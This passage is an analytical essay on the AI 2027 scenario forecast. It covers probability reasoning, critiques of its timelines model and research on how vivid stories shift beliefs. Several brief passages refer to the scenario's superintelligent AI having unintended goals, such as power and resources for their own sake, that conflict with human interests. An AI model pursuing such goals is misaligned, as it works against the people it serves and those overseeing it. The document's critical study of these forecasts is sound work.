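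Writers are also supposed to ask whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A scenario about a treaty fails this test if both countries could gain by cheating and neither tries. One reader objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, and gave Trump's tariffs as an example. The team allows for actors who don't follow their interests, but wants the writer to explain why. The objection still seems fair for forecasts of what one particular president will do.

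The team caught a mistake in its own work this way while drafting the story that became AI 2040. It wanted the story to have America and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. But each country would need technology to check that the other was complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. The team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and moved verification up its list of real policy priorities.

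A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should demand one, but it isn't enough to win the contract. Writing a scenario can also make people too confident in it, because they have pictured that future in detail and not the others. The team therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, which is close to what scenario planners have always advised.

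### A three-hour version

People can try writing a scenario without spending several person-years on it. Kokotajlo's group sessions allow three hours for writing, and he suggests that beginners take AI 2027 as given up to the point where they disagree and continue from there. They can also start with a single trend, as in the following invented example.

Suppose someone writing a scenario in late 2026 starts with the size of the largest training run. CFG puts it at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for 2024, and the writer assumes that it triples every year. She chooses one actor, the government of an American state with many data centres, and decides how it responds in each period. She then adds a branch for 2029 in which the state stops connecting new data centres to the grid, and guesses that the largest run grows only 1.5-fold that year.

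| Period | What the state government does | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Speeds up permits for power plants to gain tax revenue | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | Makes data centres pay for new power lines after household bills rise | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029, branch A | Continues to connect new data centres | 1.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2029, branch B | Stops connecting new data centres | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |

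CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training runs of up to 10²⁹ operations will be feasible by 2030, and branch A passes that limit a year early. The writer has to slow the tripling or explain where the extra electricity comes from. The world in branch B isn't in equilibrium, because if one state stops connecting data centres, companies will build in another. She needs several states to act together, or a reason why the companies can't move.

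Companies don't always publish the size of their training runs, so she should say whose estimate will count when someone checks the story. She should also give each branch a probability, since the table alone makes them look equally likely.

She can then exchange stories with other people. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a similar workshop, where participants wrote five stages from the present to superintelligence and discussed them in groups of three. They asked each other, for example, what their median year for superintelligence would be if they had seen someone's story come true up to a given stage. Suppose a partner's median is 2035 and would still be 2035 after he saw the events the writer described for 2027 and 2028 come true. Training runs of that size wouldn't change his mind, so the two would do better to discuss what would change it than to keep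 arguing about electricity.

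## How likely a detailed storyline is

Every event an author adds to a story gives it another way to be wrong. A story in which China steals an American AI model can't be more likely than the theft itself, and setting the theft in February 2027 makes the story even less likely. *AI 2027* has so many such details that the chance of all of them coming true is practically zero.

The *AI 2027* team accepts that its full storyline is unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that specific claims are worth making even when each is improbable. So a low probability for the whole storyline isn't a criticism by itself. A critic has to ask how likely the important parts are and whether readers can identify them.

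### Multiplying the steps

The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first event, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Statisticians call this the chain rule. If a story has 20 steps and its author is 90% sure of each, given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the author is 80% sure of each step, the probability is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

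People easily forget to estimate each step's probability given the steps before it, which often makes the combined probability too low. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination, assumed a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one upset doesn't refute a 2% forecast. The problem is that a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than forecasters had thought, so his chance of clearing the fourth should be above 50%.

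Lifland thinks the main steps in AI 2027 are linked in this way. If AI systems fully automate coding within a year, that suggests automation needed less computing power and fewer new methods than it might have, so the rest of the way to superintelligence is probably shorter too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives early automation a 20% chance and, averaging over all possible dates for automation, gives superintelligence a 30% chance of following within a year. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of both. But if early automation raises the chance that superintelligence follows within a year to 60%, the correct figure is 12%.

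A dispute about the speed of AI research depended on the same point. The authors had estimated that researchers without AI help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, which takes about one year in the story. The blogger Steve Newman called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that if 5% of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can never go more than 20 times as fast, however fast the rest gets. Newman argued that every part of AI research would have to accelerate enormously, and he expected at least one part not to.

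Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than people do. They would speed up every part of pure mathematics, because they could do every part. AIs better than the best human researchers at everything would likewise speed up every research task at once. On this view, the many things Newman thinks must go right mostly reduce to one assumption, that such AIs exist. Greenblatt's reply seems right about tasks that need only thought, but experiments also need chips, and he agreed that a shortage of computing power could matter a great deal.

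### Wrong in the details, right in outline

Kokotajlo's 2021 story had AI first beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in late 2022. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed this among the misses and still called the story a "basically reasonable history" of the four years. He was judging the outline, which is true if any of the detailed stories that fit it comes true. The outline's probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of those stories.

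For AI 2027, the authors made themselves choose one specific set of goals for the AI, which wants things like power and resources for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But the plot works with any goals that nobody intended and that conflict with human interests. If a forecaster gave four different sets of such goals a 15% chance each, there would be a 60% chance that the AI's goals fit the plot, even though a story that specified any one set would probably have the goals wrong.

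Authors can show this by writing the story as a series of claims, from general to specific. In the table below, each row includes everything in the rows above it. The probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI automates nearly all AI research by the end of 2035 | 60% |
| It does so by the end of 2028 | 24% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 12% |
| The superintelligence has goals that nobody intended | 6% |
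| Its goals are the particular ones in the story | 0.9% |
| A committee has voted 6–4 to keep using its predecessor | 0.1% |

Someone who believed these numbers would be almost certain that the full story won't happen but would still have good reason to worry. Many decisions depend only on the upper rows. For example, a company deciding whether to protect its models from spies needs to know whether a rival state will want them, but it matters little whether the theft would happen in February or June.

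The coarser claim has to be definite, though. The author has to state it before the events, with a deadline, a probability and an outcome that a stranger could check. Otherwise an author whose story fails can keep moving to coarser claims in the table until one is true. "AI will become very important", for example, would be true in almost any future, and readers don't need a scenario to learn it.

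AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the authors endorsed AI 2027's rough date for superhuman AI, the way progress speeds up, and the general amount of strangeness, but expected many of the concrete events to be wrong. Lifland called this reading "pretty right" and added misalignment and government involvement to the points they had tried to get right. His clarification is useful, but he gave it more than a year after publication, in an interview that few of the story's readers will find.

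### Why the story runs ahead of its authors' median

Kokotajlo set the story in 2027, his modal year, although his median had already moved to 2028. The median can be later than the mode because an event that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 uses a lognormal distribution for the wait until some AI milestone, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The median wait is 4 years, and the bell curve's standard deviation, sigma, is 0.7. The most likely wait is the median multiplied by e^(−sigma²), which is 4 × e^(−0.49), or about 2.45 years.

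The forecaster's single most likely date for the milestone is in September 2027, while the median is in spring 2029. The forecaster gives the milestone about a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The chance that it arrives during 2027 is 18%, just above the 17% for 2028. A story set in 2027 would use the most likely year, but the forecaster would still put the odds against it at more than two to one.

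The same curve helps explain Alexander's advice to read AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the example, the milestone has an 80% chance of coming later than June 2027, so a story that places it in that month is at the 80th percentile for speed but still close to the peak of the curve.

Shocks such as a war or a market crash are one reason for the long tail. If each of the three shocks in Yitzi's rival scenario has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%. The chance is lower if the shocks tend to happen together, as they would if a war over Taiwan crashed the market, but it can't fall below 30%.

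The most likely story also depends on how the author divides up the possibilities. As in the example of the eight obstacles, the most likely single combination is the one with no shocks, at 34%. But the most likely number of shocks is one, at 44%, so an author who starts by choosing the most likely number has to include one shock.

How much a shock matters depends on its size. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that President Trump's tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted the figure but noted that the computing power behind the largest AI models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget would make up the loss in about six weeks. They allowed for a delay of a few months and thought a full recession might matter more.

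Writing a story stage by stage can make its dates too early, even if no shocks occur. Suppose two stages must follow one another, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so an author who uses the medians will have both stages done in two years. But the chance that both take one year is only 36%, and the median for the total is six years. Lifland gives a real example from his later forecasts. His median date for an AI better than top experts at everything is three years after his median date for automated coding, yet his median for the gap between them is only 1.25 years.

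### Why details make a story seem more likely

Experiments on judgment suggest that detail can mislead readers, who often raise their estimate of a storyline's likelihood with each added detail when they should lower it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known experiments on how people judge the probability of detailed descriptions in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

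Another experiment in the same paper is much closer to a scenario forecast. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The longer story's estimate was more than three times as high, presumably because an invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations. Each participant saw only one version, just as someone who reads a scenario doesn't see the shorter claim alongside it.

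In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for a university football team were more inclined to predict that it would earn a place in a major end-of-season game, but these results were weaker and depended on which measure Carroll used.

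Tversky and Derek Koehler studied a third effect, called unpacking, in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had an unnatural cause. The average answer was 32%. Other students gave separate estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes, and these added up to 53%. The true figure was about 8%. For natural causes, the total rose from 58% to 73% when students estimated heart disease and cancer separately. Listing the parts of a category reminds people of cases they had overlooked, though it doesn't change how often the category occurs.

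Some of the original work and later studies limit all three findings. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999) that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", in which case their answer about Linda isn't an error in arithmetic. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin reported in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010) that small payments for correct answers reduced the error, and discussion in groups of two or three reduced it much more.

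Imagining an event doesn't always make it seem likelier. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about vague symptoms that were hard to picture judged the disease less likely. Unpacking a category into examples can have a similar effect. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples could lower people's estimate for the whole category.

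These results suggest that the danger is greatest when a story is easy to picture and each event gives a reason for the next. AI 2027 was written to have both qualities. It also unpacks only one side of the question, describing the route to superintelligence month by month while leaving all the ways AI might develop more slowly as a single vague possibility. Yitzi's scenario unpacks the other side, and someone who read only that one might make the opposite mistake. However, the experiments used a sentence or a short exercise, so they don't show how large the effect of a long scenario is.

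### The model behind the date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model, a computer simulation published with the scenario, to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long various software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time, called the AI's time horizon. The simulation began in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and its central estimate was that the first doubling would take 4.5 months.

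Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. The superexponential doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many of them take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, at which point the curve reaches an infinite time horizon.

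In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model that focused mainly on this curve. The authors had chosen the 10% with little explanation and hadn't varied it in their simulations, although the result is very sensitive to it. The table shows this sensitivity for two time horizons used as thresholds for a superhuman coder, Jurkovic's 1.5 months of working time and Lifland's 10 years. It leaves out the model's other adjustments, including the speedup from AIs helping with research.

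| How long each doubling takes | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's target is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's, but with the 10% curve it takes only eight months longer to reach. The choice of curve matters far more, moving the date for Lifland's target by almost four years.

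Peter Johnson had already noticed that the 45 months don't depend on how capable AI is at the start, so even an extremely weak system would become AGI within a few years. When he set the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" that couldn't handle arbitrary starting points, but they thought it was a real possibility for AI as it was in 2025. They gave a fuller answer in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that if doublings get quicker as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should also start with a much longer doubling time. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first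 doubling and roughly 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the objection about such a weak AI, but it doesn't show that 10% is the right number for the AIs that exist.

### Should the curve bend upward at all?

The authors had two main arguments for superexponential growth. One is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The other concerns the skills that long tasks require, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing mistakes. Lifland thinks that an AI able to do a 100-year task already has most of what it needs for a 500-year one, whereas getting from one minute to five takes many separate pieces of knowledge.

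The first argument depends on how one defines a time horizon. If it measures the difficulty of a task, an infinite horizon sounds absurd, because some tasks would defeat any AI. Lifland defines it relative to people, so the AI only has to do whatever people can do, at least as efficiently. Filan pointed out that this comparison is complicated because METR's times come from people who succeeded, so a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour counts as a one-hour task. An AI that did such tasks 30% of the time would be far better than most people and still fall short of a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability.

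Even if Lifland is right, he has shown only that the curve must bend at some point. Filan asked why that should be in 2027 and not in 2053. Lifland replied that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had chosen the shape by estimating the relative difficulty of various jumps in time horizon, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and by giving some weight to past data. This is a sensible approach, but the shape is still a matter of intuition, and it can move the forecast by years.

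Past data can't show when superhuman coders will arrive. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves through them, each based on a different argument about which points to trust. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders arrive in less than a year, in ten years, or never. He endorsed none of the curves. The AI Futures Project liked this section of his critique and said it would have fit on its own blog.

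The debate made Lifland more confident in the disputed assumption of superexponential growth. He conceded that his original reasoning was underdeveloped and, after further thought, raised the assumption's weight from 45% to 90%. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting that weight to about zero in a copy of the code because the assumption looked suspicious, before the blogger had read titotal.

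### What the authors changed

The critics also found plain errors. The most important was in the calculation of the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up research. Lifland's central estimates were 1.1 for the present and 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. He had meant to interpolate between the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, giving a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated between the multipliers themselves and gave 3.06, so research sped up too early in the forecast.

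titotal found the problem by running the model backward. For 2022 it produced a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had made researchers slower than they would have been with no AI at all. The authors hadn't run this check before they published. Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

The corrections, Johnson's points and a few small improvements by the team moved this method's median date, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

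The second method, which the forecasters preferred, was supposed to start by extending a trend in scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. But the code didn't use the fitted trend. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves for when AI would reach a top score. titotal at first accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then apologised when they showed him the table listing them. The forecasters agreed that the RE-Bench step was basically pointless and blamed the deadline.

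The AI 2027 website also had a misleading graph, which showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply into 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later compared new AI models with this curve in public. It was a sketch made separately from the simulation, in which each doubling was supposed to be 15% quicker than the last instead of 10%, and it had a bug of its own. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland had planned to replace it but ran out of time. The authors apologised but argued that the mistake had weakened their case, because the sketch was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the simulation and new AI models would have looked better against the real forecast. They may be right, but readers couldn't have known that the curve was a separate sketch.

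### Did the model lend the story too much authority?

titotal objected to people basing life decisions on the model because he thought it had neither a strong theory nor a good fit to data. Lifland replied that they can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and he thinks a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. He adds that a person could put a 10% chance on AGI arriving during law school and still reasonably decide to go. Like titotal, he recommends plans that work under great uncertainty, so they differ mainly on whether this model helps anyone to make them.

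Lifland is persuasive on the value of publishing. The model was specific enough for critics to correct, and they did. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi recommends this way of getting good criticism, by posting a wrong answer at length and then listening. The 30% that remained after the corrections also supports the modest claim that 2027 was a serious possibility, if one accepts the model's other assumptions.

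But the presentation suggested that the scenario relied on the model more than it did. On launch day, Alexander said that one of its advantages over earlier scenarios was that it could "show receipts", and he sent readers to the research section for the model. Lifland later estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the scenario's reviewers had looked at the model's write-up, so the long list of reviewers was no evidence that the model was sound. One participant in the debate reported that most of the non-specialists he had talked to were extremely surprised to learn that the story hadn't come out of the models. That is only an anecdote, but one would expect this misunderstanding when a website puts a story next to technical forecasts.

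The authors say they tried not to overclaim. The front page accurately described the scenario as "informed by" trends, wargames and expert feedback, and it compared the task to predicting a third world war. The write-up also showed several forecasters' results, some much later than 2027. At publication, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. This was later than either method gave with his settings, because he expected the factors the methods left out to cause delays more often than not.

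The model gave the story more authority than it deserved. Corrections moved the model's median by more than two years, so it couldn't support one particular year. The disputed curve seemed to back up the forecasters' judgment but was itself based on that judgment. Their judgment deserved some weight because of their forecasting records, but readers should have been able to see that they were relying on it. The team later added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It has since replaced the model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the new dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

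## What a vivid scenario does to readers' beliefs

Many readers of AI 2027 never opened its timelines model, so if the scenario changed their minds, it was probably the story that persuaded them. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how AI 2027 affects readers' beliefs. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other stories and with shorter messages about AI.

People who study persuasion separate beliefs from attitudes. *Stories in Action*, a review of storytelling in public policy, defines a belief as an expectation about how likely something is, and an attitude as how favourably someone views it. After reading AI 2027, someone could think superintelligence by 2030 is much more likely than they did before and still hold the same view of AI regulation.

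### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, took the idea of "transportation" from the psychologist Richard Gerrig. It means being absorbed in a story, with attention, feelings and mental images focused on its events. To measure it, they developed a scale of 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind had wandered. In their first experiments, students read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and found fewer false notes in it.

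These results could just mean that people get absorbed in stories they already agree with. So in their last experiment, with 258 participants, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed. Those people also took on fewer of the story's beliefs. Someone who reads AI 2027 looking for errors, to earn the $100 its authors offer for finding one, is similarly detached, and the story probably changes that person's mind less.

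In Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how much it changed readers' beliefs. This is awkward for scenario forecasters, who rely on a note at the top to explain how readers should take the story. But Green and Brock didn't test notes that give odds, which are more informative than the word "fiction".

AI 2027 is also an unusual story because its main characters are companies and AI systems, so readers have hardly anyone to identify with. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the research since then, lists three elements of a narrative: characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that link the events. AI 2027 has plenty of events and causes. The review also describes evidence that people pay closest attention at suspenseful moments, and suggests that they may turn critical when a story contradicts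 their own experience. An AI engineer might stop believing the story at a step that other readers don't notice.

Individual studies used to disagree about whether stories persuade. Some found that readers moved away from the story's viewpoint, according to *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined the experiments in *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016). The correlation between reading a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. It was 0.23 for behaviour, but only five studies had measured that.

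A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who read the story and people who didn't. If opinions follow a bell curve, nearly two-thirds of the readers would be closer to the story's view than the average non-reader is. The effect is real, but most readers would still think roughly what they thought before.

An author choosing between a story and a technical report needs to know whether the story would persuade people more than the report would. Simon Zebregs and colleagues compared stories with statistics in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages. Statistics had the larger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had the larger effect on what people intended to do. In research on misinformation, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* points out that the studies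 in which corrections told as stories succeed often compare them with no correction at all, so those studies don't show whether stories work better than plain corrections. AI 2027 may therefore owe more of its influence to the number of people who finished it than to stories being better at changing beliefs, since far fewer people would have read the supplements alone.

### Making a distant risk feel close

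Some researchers think stories work by making a remote risk feel close to the reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a program that helps people write about their own future. Participants describe their circumstances, the program writes the start of a matching scenario, and they continue the story for six or seven minutes while a language model suggests phrases.

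They ran two experiments. The first, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and those using the program wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because training grants had been cut. The second, with 894 people, was about satellite security, and the program's users wrote about a day disrupted by a cyberattack. Each experiment had two randomly chosen comparison groups. One read an expert's story on the same subject, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the program's effects in standard deviations.

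| Comparison | How close the risk felt | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites, against the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The program made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly changed attitudes only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject changed their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly changed theirs. The two experiments also differed in other ways,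 including the questions about attitudes, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

If this is right, a scenario about superintelligence would probably have the most effect on people who have never thought about the subject, and the least on members of the existing camps, who write most of the reviews. Reviews would then be a poor guide to the scenario's effect on everyone else.

The participants' comments also suggest that specific detail can help or hurt a story. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. It helped some people picture the consequences and gave others something specific to reject. The most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also became so interested in their own predicament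 that they thought less about the policy. All the measurements came straight after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

A similar experiment on climate change had a more disappointing result. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. A third of the parents read a factual report. The others read letters that an AI had written as if from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child, using the child's name and details.

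The letters increased empathy for people living in 2050 by 0.63 points for the stranger's version and 0.54 for the child's. Support for a package of climate policies changed by −0.01 and −0.05 points on a seven-point scale, indistinguishable from zero. The parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Donations were 3 and 4 percentage points higher in the letter groups, but this could easily be chance. Using the child's name made no detectable difference.

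In an unplanned analysis, Powdthavee and colleagues found that the letters made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 and 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. They suggest that seeing two contrasting futures together may have made the good one seem harder to reach. If so, AI 2027's second ending might make a good outcome look less likely. But people who read the factual report also saw both futures, so the difference, if real, must have come from something about the letters, and the experiment can't show that the pairing was responsible.

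Another weakness of the experiment is that the analysis included only the 1,654 of 2,422 eligible participants who had read both futures. That left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The people who finished the letters may have differed from those who gave up, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The researchers had announced the rule beforehand, so they couldn't have chosen it to suit the results, but that doesn't remove the problem.

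A scenario can also make a risk seem closer by giving it an early date. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and didn't increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups given a date were somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology than the control group.

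According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. The study's messages were short and contained no story, and without one, an early date seems to give readers a reason to dismiss the message. A month-by-month account might make an early date more convincing, which was one of the hopes behind AI 2027.

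### Messages about AI catastrophe

Critics often say that stories about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and others read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

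The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small, statistically insignificant and in the other direction. Every group in that experiment rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

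This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias. But critics also worry about what governments and funders do, which a survey of readers can't settle. A few hundred influential readers of AI 2027 could change a budget without changing average public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open questions.

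Warnings of catastrophe may also be a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. The researchers want more public pressure for AI regulation, and one of them works at CFG, the think tank with five scenarios of its own. They argue that AI 2027 "feels" unrealistic because most people underestimate exponential growth, and that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They didn't test AI 2027, so neither explanation is a finding about it. The second relies on terror management theory, which describes how people respond to reminders of death. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues failed to replicate one of that theory's classic results.

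Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample themselves, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war. They say it succeeded in mobilising the public even though its subject was mass death. They explain this by saying that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, whereas nobody remembers an AI takeover. That may be true, but it is an explanation after the fact.

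Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event about the risk of extinction from AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Roughly 180 people attended. Before and after the event, 89 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

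The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed most:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
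| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

These groups started with similar estimates and ended with different ones. That comes close to belief polarisation, but the fall in the experts' estimates came from only two people and could easily be due to chance. People's first estimates didn't significantly predict whether they would change them, so the results show no sign that believers and sceptics moved apart.

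The study of Soares's talk had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote it. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. As in the As-If Machine results, newcomers changed their views more than people who knew the subject.

*conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal experiment closer in content to AI 2027. Forty-two people from an online AI forum's chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation. About half first imagined being a US president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining the crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but with about 20 people in each group, the result only justifies running a larger experiment.

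### Judging evidence unequally

A classic experiment seems to show that people who disagree move further apart after reading the same evidence. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 48 students, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results between the two methods for half the students, so that neither side could favour the study it agreed with just because its method was better.

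Students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.4 to the study that found deterrence and −1.8 to the other study. Opponents gave the same studies, in that order, −2.1 and 0.1. This is biased assimilation, meaning that people judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with what they already believe.

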